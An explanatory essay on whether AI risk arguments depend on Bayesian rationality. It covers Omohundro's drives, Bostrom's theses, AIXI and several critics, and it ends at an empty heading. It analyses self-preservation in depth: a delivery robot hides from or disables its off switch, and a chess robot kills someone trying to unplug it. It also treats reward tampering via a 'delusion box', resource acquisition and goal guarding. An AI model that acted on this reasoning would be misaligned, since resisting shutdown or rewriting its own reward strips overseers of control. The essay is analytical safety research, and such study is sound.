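# Bayesian Rationality in Advanced AI Agents and Whether Dangerous Goals Require It

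## What a Bayesian agent is, and what the question asks

A Bayesian agent attaches a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action whose results are best on average. Bayesian rationality is the standard of believing and acting this way. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on probability appeared in 1763, and statisticians, economists and philosophers have since built large parts of their fields on the idea. Many arguments that advanced AI could seriously harm people start from the assumption that the AI is an ideal Bayesian agent, and draw conclusions from what such an agent would do. Real AI systems fit that description poorly, at least on the surface. Companies train neural networks on data, and no engineer writes a list of beliefs or a table of values into them. The question is whether the arguments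 are weaker for AI systems that don't fit the description, or hold regardless.

### Probabilities, updating and choice

A probability here is a degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence, running from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that, at any one time, no credence is negative, and credences over a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true add up to 1. The second is that when an agent learns something, it must set its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to 0, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

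Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to an office. Route A takes 10 minutes if a door along the way is open and 40 if it is locked. Route B always takes 20. Before getting any information about the door, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the door being locked. This starting belief is its prior. A sensor reports "open" or "locked" and is right 80% of the time, whether the door is open or locked.

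The door and sensor together allow four possibilities: open and correctly reported (0.4), open but reported locked (0.1), locked and correctly reported (0.4), and locked but reported open (0.1). An "open" reading rules out the two cases where the sensor reports "locked", leaving 0.4 for an open door and 0.1 for a locked one. Doubling both makes them add up to 1, so the robot's posterior, its belief after the evidence, is 0.2 that the door is locked.

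Bayes' rule packs these steps into one line. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, and $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. After an "open" reading, the rule gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.2 that the door is locked. After a "locked" reading, it gives 0.8.

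None of this tells the robot where to go. For that it needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and a way of combining utilities with probabilities. The standard way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out, is to rank actions by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action $a$ and possible states of the world $s$,

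$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid E)\,u(a, s).$$

Let the robot's utility be minus the number of minutes it travels. After an "open" reading, route A takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes on average, which is less than B's 20, so the robot takes A. After a "locked" reading, A would take 34 minutes on average, so it takes B. The two routes are equally good when the chance that the door is locked is one in three. Without a sensor, the robot would expect A to take 25 minutes and would always choose B. Acting on the readings reduces its average trip to 18 minutes.

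A robot's utility could depend only on whether the parcel arrives within 25 minutes, rather than on how many minutes the trip takes. Route A then succeeds with probability 0.8 after an "open" reading, while B is certain to succeed, so this robot takes B whatever the sensor reports. It has the same beliefs as the first robot but a different goal. In this framework, $u$ fully specifies an agent's goal, and neither formula limits which outcomes can have high utility.

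### The same choices without the calculation

A single instruction could replace the first robot's software: take A if the sensor reads "open", otherwise take B. This rule uses no prior and does no multiplication, but it produces the same choices as the Bayesian robot, so an observer who saw only the readings and the routes could not tell the two apart.

A system whose choices match those of some expected-utility maximizer, whatever goes on inside it, is an as-if maximizer. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether utility is ever more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some treat it as a real quantity, such as strength of desire, and others as merely a convenient way to represent preferences. The best-known theorem in the field, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns only the representation: preferences that obey its four axioms rank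 gambles just as some utility function's expected values would. (Whether competence forces an agent to obey such axioms is a separate and contested matter.)

The word "some" matters because the one-line rule matches a Bayesian with any prior between 1/9 and 2/3, not just 0.5. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) makes the general point in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model (whatever lets a system predict the results of its actions), so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. This is a problem for safety because a record of good conduct may fit a harmless utility function and a harmful one equally well.

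The two robots can choose different routes if the sensor degrades until it is right only 60% of the time. An "open" reading then leaves a 0.4 chance that the door is locked, so route A takes 22 minutes on average. A Bayesian robot that knows about the fault switches to B, while the robot following the rule still takes A.

The same ambiguity arises with transformers, the network design behind most language models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that earlier work on language could not separate true Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts, because nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing networks on tasks where the exact answer is available. In one such test, in *Universal priors* (2026), a trained transformer's estimates came very close to those of an exact Bayesian method. Such agreement makes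 the network an as-if Bayesian on those tasks, but it does not show how the network computes its estimates. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) therefore uses Bayesian prediction as a benchmark without assuming that a trained network follows it. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian prediction must meet.

Exact calculation is infeasible for most real problems. Twenty doors, each open or locked, give more than a million combinations, and a planner must also compare sequences of actions. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* concludes that every physical thing with goals is at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes toward certain results without being a utility maximizer. Pseudo-agents lie on a spectrum that starts with the thermostat. If that is right, no dangerous system will be an exact Bayesian agent, and the question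 is how close to one a system must be to be dangerous.

### Three parts, and capability besides

In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa (2014) distinguishes using probabilities for all uncertainty from maximizing expected utility, though decision theory has coupled the two. Updating the probabilities by Bayes' rule is a third part of being a Bayesian agent. A system can have one of these without the others, as variations on the robot show. The averages assume that the door really is locked on half of all trips and that the sensor is right 80% of the time.

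| Robot | Holds probabilities | Updates by Bayes' rule | Maximizes expected utility | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | 18 minutes |
| Keeps its prior of 0.5 whatever the sensor reads | yes | no | yes | 20 minutes |
| Reports the chance that the door is locked and leaves the choice to someone else | yes | yes | no | depends on who chooses |
| Picks the route whose worst case is least bad | no | no | no | 20 minutes |
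| Follows the one-line rule | no | no | no | 18 minutes |
| Bayesian that starts out certain the door is open | yes | yes | yes | 25 minutes |

Worst-case planning has serious defenders. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a health official deciding on a vaccine that will prevent some infant deaths and may cause others, with no good evidence of how many it would prevent or cause. They argue that inventing a probability and acting on it is less rational than admitting ignorance. They describe two ways to decide without a probability: plan for the worst case, or keep to a default unless there is good reason to leave it.

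The last row of the table separates Bayesian rationality from general capability, meaning how well a system achieves results across many kinds of task, by any method. A robot that assigns zero probability to a door being locked will still assign it zero after any number of "locked" readings, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero. The robot satisfies both core norms, yet it is seven minutes slower per trip than a rule with no beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues make the same point about a person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless. Bayesians call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further constraints, such as spreading belief evenly where there is no reason to favour one possibility.

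Capability can also be measured without assuming anything about what goes on inside a system, including whether it holds probabilities. Levine's example is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On one suite of software tasks, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026.

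An agent may still need some internal structure to succeed across many different situations. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. An agent that kept succeeding through such rewirings would have to track what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem to this effect, which Levine explains. It applies to an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its surroundings, and that learns each time which change is in force. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the agent's choices determine an approximately correct causal model of everything that bears on its utility. The theorem does not require Bayes' rule, because it leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. But "nearly as well as possible" means close to the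 highest expected utility, so an agent that meets the condition is already close to an as-if maximizer on those problems.

### Agents as active predictors

Neuroscience offers a second formal picture of an agent, which Levine sets beside the utility maximizer. Here the agent is an active predictor. It chooses its belief $q$ from a limited family of manageable distributions, and after an observation $x$ it adopts the one that minimizes a quantity called variational free energy:

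$$F(q, x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log P(x).$$

The first term measures how far the belief is from the exact Bayesian posterior. The second is the agent's surprise at the observation, which does not depend on $q$. Lowering $F$ therefore moves the belief closer to the posterior, and if the family contains every distribution, minimizing $F$ gives the posterior exactly.

The agent's goal is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations it is set to bring about. The agent prefers actions whose expected observations are unsurprising under $g$, and gives a bonus to actions it will learn from. Setting $u = \log g$ converts between the two descriptions. For example, if $g$ gives each of the delivery robot's travel times a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{minutes}}$, the robot ranks the routes as before when there is no bonus.

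The two kinds of agent can choose differently because of the bonus. After a "locked" reading, taking route A would settle whether the door is locked, and that information is worth about 0.5 in natural-log units. The 14 extra minutes reduce $g$ by far more than that, so the active predictor takes B. If time is measured in hours instead, $g$ falls sixty times more slowly, and the extra time reduces it by only about 0.23. The active predictor then takes A to find out whether the door is locked. An expected-utility maximizer would not change its choice, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. It values information only for the better decisions that may follow.

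An active predictor thus holds probabilities and approximates Bayesian updating, but optimizes something other than expected utility. It can still have harmful goals, because $g$ can favour harmful observations just as $u$ can reward harmful outcomes.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A goal is dangerous if a system pursuing it competently and without restraint would seriously harm or disempower people. Is Bayesian rationality necessary for a goal to be dangerous, or could a system that lacks one or all of the three parts pursue such a goal just as effectively? Is it sufficient, so that a system with all three parts would have dangerous goals for that reason alone?

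The robot that minimizes its travel time is fully Bayesian and threatens nobody, so being Bayesian does not by itself make an agent dangerous. Levine remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. An argument that Bayesian rationality is enough to make advanced AI dangerous needs a further premise, either about which utility functions advanced systems are likely to have or about what pursuing almost any utility function would lead to.

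Whether dangerous goals require a Bayesian agent is harder to judge. A one-line rule could guide the drone with the bomb, so small-scale harm doesn't require one. The dispute is over whether anything much simpler than a Bayesian agent could achieve a goal in unfamiliar situations and despite people trying to stop it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, argues that the case for existential risk from AI does not depend on expected-utility maximization, and that the concern should be powerful optimization more generally. One commenter replied that language models get their capabilities by imitating human text, and expected imitation to stall near the level of the best humans. In the commenter's view, a system far beyond that level would have to choose actions for their consequences, and utility maximization captures the essence of doing so. Developers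 now also train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, so the models' recent progress is not a test of a prediction about imitation alone.

Another reply is that theorists focus on expected utility because they have no good formal account of goal-directed systems weaker than expected-utility maximizers, and so do not really know how to reason about them. If that is the main reason, theorists use the Bayesian agent in arguments about AI risk more because the mathematics is available than because of evidence about what a dangerous system would be like.

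## The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, and the agent they assume

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. One step in his argument is the claim that such systems will turn themselves into something close to Bayesian agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reached much the same conclusion with a looser idea of rationality. If Bostrom's version works, the argument does not need the Bayesian picture of minds, so objections to that picture do not refute it.

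### Omohundro's route through rationality

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro defines an intelligent system broadly, as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His running example is a robot whose goal is to play chess.

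A change to the robot's own software affects every game it will play afterward, so a robot that can predict this has a strong reason to improve itself. A careless change could alter its goal, so it also has a reason to study itself first. The goal may be hard to find in its code, and later versions of the robot will make changes too, so it has a reason to write the goal down clearly for them. If it cares about both chess and checkers, it has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, which it can do with a utility function.

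Omohundro then argues that the robot will try to behave more and more like a "rational economic agent", which is the same thing as a Bayesian agent. He says that once it has a utility function and behaves this way, it will protect the function from modification, guard against corruption of whatever measures its success, protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives, and expects them to be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

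His support for the claim about rationality is a theorem from economics. As he states it, an agent either behaves as a Bayesian agent would or is open to losing resources and getting nothing back. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever without ending up better off by their own lights. (Philosophers dispute whether avoiding such losses forces an agent to maximize expected utility; Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, names Omohundro as one inspiration for the argument that it does.)

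People and animals can remain quite inconsistent because economic competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. A system that redesigns itself can look for every weakness it might have, and Omohundro expects it to remove them all unless doing so would take too many resources. An earlier talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), states more bluntly that self-improvement makes all systems converge on a small class of rational economic agents, whatever their starting design.

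Omohundro (2013) adds in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* that designers will want approximately rational systems, which is a reason to expect them that doesn't depend on self-improvement. For example, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, at $50,000 apiece. If a crude rocket has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage (made-up figures), the expected damage is $10,000 and firing is a waste. A control system that consistently weighs the cost of firing against the expected damage will do better than one that doesn't.

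Omohundro grants that agents can't achieve ideal rationality in practice. Finding the best action by brute force over $N$ time steps, with $S$ possible inputs and $A$ possible actions at each step, takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ computations, which is $10^{21}$ when $N$, $S$ and $A$ are all 10. But he claims that the drives still appear in any sufficiently powerful approximation.

The appeal to designers made more sense for a missile controller than it does for a trained neural network, because the network's engineers select for good results and don't check that all its choices fit one utility function.

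### Which drives depend on it

Most of the drives don't require systems to come close to the rational ideal, although Omohundro didn't present them that way at first. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he derives them from expected utility. A future in which someone has unplugged the chess robot has very low utility for it, so maximizing expected utility leads it to prevent the unplugging. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he drops utilities and probabilities. He argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, then you should try to stay on. He gives four more sentences of the same form and says they apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria.

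The first five rows below come from that post and the last two from his earlier accounts.

| Drive | What gives the chess robot a reason | Does the reason depend on approximating a rational economic agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | it plays no chess when off | no |
| Acquiring resources | more resources mean better chess | no |
| Keeping its goal | a different goal means less chess | no, though guarding a utility function presupposes having one |
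| Copying itself | copies can play more chess | no |
| Improving its algorithms | better algorithms mean better chess | no |
| Removing its inconsistencies | each one is a possible loss | this is the drive toward that ideal |
| Balancing resources among its subsystems | one subsystem would add more expected utility than another | yes |

The 2016 post doesn't give a separate sentence to the drive that would turn the robot into a Bayesian agent. Critics have also found this drive the easiest to attack. In the LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. They accept the weaker claim, that an AI of generic design could develop the drives. They think he hasn't defended the assumptions needed for the stronger claim, that it very likely would.

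Their main objection is that even if the theorem shows that anything other than a maximizer is exploitable, it doesn't follow that a system will have a drive to become a maximizer. Exact calculation takes too much computation, so the system could get only part of the benefit of maximizing. Being exploitable in theory may also do little harm in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't keep losing money to the same trick forever. Groups of agents might even agree to stay less than fully rational for the sake of cohesion.

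Another objection is more damaging because it follows from Omohundro's own reasoning. A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that doesn't fully understand its own values could therefore lose some of them irrevocably by becoming a maximizer. Omohundro holds that systems will guard their goals against careless changes, and rewriting tangled, half-understood values as one utility function looks like such a change.

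Armstrong and colleagues also point out that humans have goals but seldom try to become more rational. They add that any sequence of decisions fits some utility function, so calling a system a maximizer lets us predict nothing unless we also know something about its function. They would still keep Omohundro's model, much as economists keep supply and demand curves. The designer of a real system can then explain where the system departs from the model and whether that makes it safer.

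### Bostrom's thinner notion of intelligence

Bostrom makes two claims without mentioning utilities or Bayes' rule. The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so even a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on an island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are surviving, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving technology and gaining resources.

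If the first thesis is right, we cannot assume that a very intelligent system will have acquired kind values. Even a system with a pointless goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, might not leave people alone if the second thesis is right, because people could threaten its work and because they and their surroundings are made of matter it could use.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he deliberately requires no more than that. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom doesn't need to settle whether it is, because the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants. Bostrom writes that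 a system can fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful.

In defending the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom even allows for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. He is answering the objection that a very intelligent mind would be bound to discover moral truths, and that believing them would be enough to motivate it. That objection would not apply to a system without recognizable beliefs, which Bostrom says might be just as good at reaching goals.

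Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro about inconsistency. An agent whose probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability, will accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss if a clever enough bookmaker offers them. But an agent that never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, loses little by being incoherent and saves itself some effort. Bostrom sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove all its incoherence, or to seek knowledge it has no use for. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

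A footnote about resources does rely on expected utility. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximizes expected utility, then after making them it will still see a tiny chance that it miscounted, and it will keep spending resources on checking as long as it has no better use for them. An agent that simply predicts that it has made 32 paperclips has no reason to continue. So the claim that even modest goals lead to unlimited expansion depends on the agent assigning probabilities and maximizing expected utility. When the goal has no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, expansion requires only that the agent predict that more metal means more paperclips.

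Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) restates both theses in almost the same words. Its first chapter also describes an optimal Bayesian agent, an ideal too demanding for any physical computer, and presents AI research as a search for workable approximations to it. Bostrom doesn't derive either thesis from that ideal. A reader can reject it as a picture of perfect reasoning and still accept the case for worrying about systems that predict and plan well.

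### The self-preservation argument on two premises

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal for the future has reason to preserve itself, because it can often do more to achieve that goal if it still exists. Two premises about a system are enough to support this argument.

1. It predicts that its plan will fail if someone switches it off.
2. It prefers plans that it predicts will succeed to plans that it predicts will fail.

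Let $r(p)$ be the single result that the system predicts for a plan $p$, and let $G$ be the set of results that count as success. Let $L$ be the set of plans that, by its own prediction, let the switch-off go ahead in time to matter. The premises then become

$$r(p) \notin G \ \text{ for every } p \in L, \qquad r(p^*) \in G \ \text{ if any available plan has a result in } G,$$

where $p^*$ is the plan the system carries out. If at least one available plan leads to success, $p^*$ must be outside $L$. In other words, the system carries out a plan that it predicts will prevent or avoid the switch-off.

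Suppose a delivery robot predicts that a technician will come to switch it off at 10:00, and its parcel can't arrive before 10:20. It predicts that the parcel won't arrive if it sets out as usual, but will arrive if it first hides in a storeroom until the technician gives up, so it hides. To make this choice, the robot only sorts its plans into those it predicts will deliver the parcel and those it predicts won't. It doesn't assign or revise probabilities or calculate averages, and its predictions could come from a neural network or a lookup table.

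The rest of the robot's ranking doesn't have to be coherent either. Suppose the robot prefers delivering the red parcel to the blue one, the blue to the green, and the green to the red. No utility function fits those preferences, so the robot doesn't even act as if it were maximizing one. But it still prefers delivering any parcel to delivering none, so it still hides.

An agent that maximizes expected utility would also take precautions against unlikely threats. Suppose the technician comes on one day in a hundred, without warning. A robot that predicts only the most likely outcome expects an ordinary day and ignores its switch. A Bayesian robot that cares only about the parcel gives ordinary delivery a 0.99 chance of success and gives "disable the switch, then deliver" a chance of 1. If disabling the switch has no downside for the robot, it will do so every morning. The Bayesian robot is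 more dangerous here because it acts before anyone has a reason to switch it off, while the simpler robot acts only when it sees the technician coming.

Neither robot would hurt anyone unless some available plan was both harmful and effective, and nothing in the robot's ranking counted strongly enough against it. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. The same gap would be just as deadly in a robot that only ranks plans. If it predicts that it could get the parcel delivered either by killing the technician or by hiding, it has no reason to prefer hiding.

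Each premise is false of some systems. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its programmers defined it. More computing power will never lead such a program to defend its power cable, since no move refers to one. This is correct about chess programs, and it shows that the first premise requires a world model that includes the off switch. But it has no bearing on Bayesian rationality, because a perfect Bayesian whose hypotheses covered only chess positions would ignore the cable too.

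A system also has no reason to resist shutdown if being off doesn't make its goal less likely to be achieved. Omohundro sets aside the goal of turning oneself off as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes using that goal for safety. Developers would give an AI shutdown as its only final goal, put barriers in the way, and remove them once it has done the work people want. In a more ordinary case, the delivery robot has no reason to hide if it predicts that another robot will take over the delivery. Bostrom makes the related point that software can copy itself, so an advanced program might care little about any one machine and a great deal about whether something with its goal keeps running.

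The two premises concern one system facing one threat. Proving that most goals would lead most systems to seek power requires theorems with stronger assumptions.

### Minds that are not optimizers

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) argues in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, that this approach mistakes the dangers of one kind of AI for dangers of AI in general. He writes that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky picture every intelligent system as a maximizer of reward. People are nothing like that, in his view, because their goals shift all the time and have limited influence on what they do. Some utility function might fit the behaviour of any finite system, but he compares finding one to adding epicycles to Ptolemy's astronomy. He says that even OpenCog, the AI system he works on, is guided but not rigidly driven by the formal goals it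 was designed to have.

Goertzel prefers what David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas call open-ended intelligence. In the passage he quotes, they describe intelligence as a process in which many different interacting agents become increasingly coordinated, with no goal given in advance. They see it in evolution, the growth of brains, beehives and human societies. He adds that such an intelligence reworks its own goals as it develops, and may suddenly give up one it has held for a long time.

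This doesn't defeat the two-premise argument, which needs a goal to last only as long as the plan that serves it. People are his best evidence, but even someone who has changed careers four times will step out of the way of a truck and object to being locked up while pursuing a fifth. A mind that dropped its goal whenever it met an obstacle would be safe to switch off, but it would also be bad at any task with obstacles, and few developers would want to sell it.

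Goertzel has a better argument against the idea that an AI will guard its goals and identity indefinitely. He considers two powerful competing systems, one free to build any successor it can think of and the other willing to build only successors that continue its own identity. He expects the first to win because it has more designs to choose from, and he thinks systems that insist on keeping a fixed utility function are at the same disadvantage. This is a serious problem for Omohundro's view that the utility function is a system's most precious part. The argument is less reassuring about the danger to people, because the winners Goertzel describes are "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems", and such a system has a strong reason to avoid being shut down before its successor is ready.

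Goertzel's objections about likelihood still hold. Bostrom writes that a "wide range" of goals would lead to the same instrumental ones, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%, which nobody knows. Real AI systems also won't be random draws from the space of possible minds, since people will build them, teach them and work alongside them. We can infer from the two premises how a system that meets them would behave, but not how many systems will meet them, or how many will have learned something that counts against the harmful plans.

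Weinbaum rejects the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel quotes him as saying that competence and goals evolve together and determine each other, so nobody can seriously separate them. If he is right, a very capable system might be unable to keep a foolish goal. But Weinbaum doesn't say that the goals which develop alongside competence will be kind, and he agrees that building intelligent agents to follow rigid goals is very dangerous.

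In the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch denies that minds work by Bayesian updating. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and use criticism to weed out the bad ones. He thinks the Bayesian account is especially wrong about values, because it allows only for values that experience rewards or punishes, and not for a mind that thinks of new ones.

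Even if Deutsch is right about all of that, a mind that works by conjecture and criticism can still work out that the technician is coming to switch it off and that the parcel will then stay where it is. The first premise requires only this, and a mind better than any Bayesian at finding true explanations would satisfy it more often. Deutsch, like Goertzel, does cast doubt on the permanence of goals. But a mind that can criticize its own values might come to reject harmless ones as well as dangerous ones, and his account of knowledge doesn't settle in advance which it will reject.

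### A Bayesian case against runaway self-improvement

How much damage a dangerous goal could do depends on how capable its owner becomes, and here a critic has used the Bayesian agent to argue for less alarm. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, takes on Bostrom's scenario of an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves its own intelligence faster and faster until nobody can stop it. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence $I$ as optimization power $O$, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance $R$, the system's resistance to improvement:

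$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

If the system contributes to the effort in proportion to its own intelligence and $R$ stays constant, $I$ grows exponentially. Benthall points out that $R$ might grow as well, for instance because the easy improvements come first. If $I$ starts at 1, $O = I + 1$, and $R$ is fixed at 3, $I$ reaches about 296 after 15 units of time. If instead $R = I + 2$, which also starts at 3, $I$ never grows by more than one per unit of time and is still below 16 after 15 units.

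To find out which case is realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which he takes to be part of any improvement in intelligence, and models the predictor as a Bayesian. The predictor can improve in four ways. It can calculate its updates more accurately, until they are exact. It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from a better prior, but without data it has no intelligent way of choosing one. It can also use better data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall grants that his argument isn't decisive, but he concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting its own software, and that public concern should move to who has access to data and storage.

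The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far present systems are from them, and a system could become overwhelmingly powerful well before it reached them. His model also leaves out planning, which Bostrom counts as part of intelligence. Bayes' rule doesn't include actions, and a system might get much better at finding plans without getting better at predicting.

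The limit on the prior comes from describing the system as Bayesian. When engineers change a neural network's architecture, they change what it is inclined to learn, which is roughly what a prior determines, and they keep the changes that improve its predictions on new data. A system that isn't strictly Bayesian could change its own architecture in the same way. Benthall could answer that this is just another way of learning from data, which would place it under the one factor whose recalcitrance he lists as unknown.

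The two-premise argument holds whether or not Benthall is right, because the delivery robot hid from the technician without any intelligence explosion. If he is right, a system mainly needs faster hardware and better data from the outside world to improve its predictions. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other people's computers to get such resources.

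## AIXI, the fully Bayesian agent

Omohundro and Bostrom describe their agents in words, which leaves room to argue about what they assume. A single equation completely defines AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has all three parts of Bayesian rationality in idealized form. It assigns a probability to every world that a computer program could simulate, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough for researchers to prove theorems about what it would do, and some of those theorems show weaknesses in its behavior.

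### How AIXI chooses

AIXI acts in steps. At step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and gets back a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a number $r_t$, the reward. Its choice is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language that can express any computation. Each $q$ is a program in that language that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs percepts, so each program is a hypothesis about how the world responds. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$. The last sum runs over the programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far and then go on to produce one particular future. Each program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves it. The square bracket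 holds the total reward in that future, up to the last step of AIXI's life, $m$. The other sums average over the percepts that might come back, and each "max" assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action at that later step. (Many later versions have no last step and count distant rewards for less.)

Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of weighting in 1964 as a general method of prediction. It favours simple explanations but gives every computable world some weight, so AIXI can't make the delivery robot's mistake of starting out certain that the door is open. The condition under the last sum updates the weights by removing any program that predicted a different percept from the one AIXI received. The rest keep their relative weights.

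Suppose AIXI is considering only two programs, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. Action X gives a reward of 1 if the first program is right, action Y gives a reward of 3 if the second is right, and both give nothing otherwise. X has an expected reward of 0.8 and Y of 0.6, so AIXI picks X. If X then gives no reward, AIXI rules out the first program, assigns the second a probability of 1, and switches to Y.

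Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with the environments weighted by a prior like this one. AIXI gets the top score by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped write, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AI.

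### An agent that rewrites its own inputs

Apart from the prior, nothing in AIXI's equation gives it a goal other than maximizing reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what such agents would do with a "delusion box", their term for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. A real one might be access to the hardware that issues the reward.

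Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let $P$ be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box has an expected reward of at least $P$, since a working box pays 1 every time. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if every world without a box pays full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

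$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of having one. If it expects 0.9 instead, it has to be about 91% sure.

An agent that feeds itself perfect scores can still have a reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the world, where something could overwrite it. Once the box is set to give a reward of 1 forever, the agent can lose reward only by losing its program. The agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still see threats coming. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a fixed program that always gets 0, the best policy for a reward-seeker is the same as for an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau argue that the same holds more generally, but they don't prove it.

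Ring and Orseau also consider three agents with the same beliefs and updating as the reward-seeker but different utility functions. One has a goal defined by its observations, and another wants to predict its inputs correctly. Both use the box and so stop observing the real world. The third wants to gain knowledge, and it has no lasting use for the box because it can learn more from the world than from inputs it made up. All four agents are equally Bayesian, so being Bayesian can't be why three of them cheat. Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI, since it does what its designers intended. But it could still be dangerous, because its utility function doesn't penalize experiments that kill people, and it too has reason to protect its code.

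### Interfering with reward

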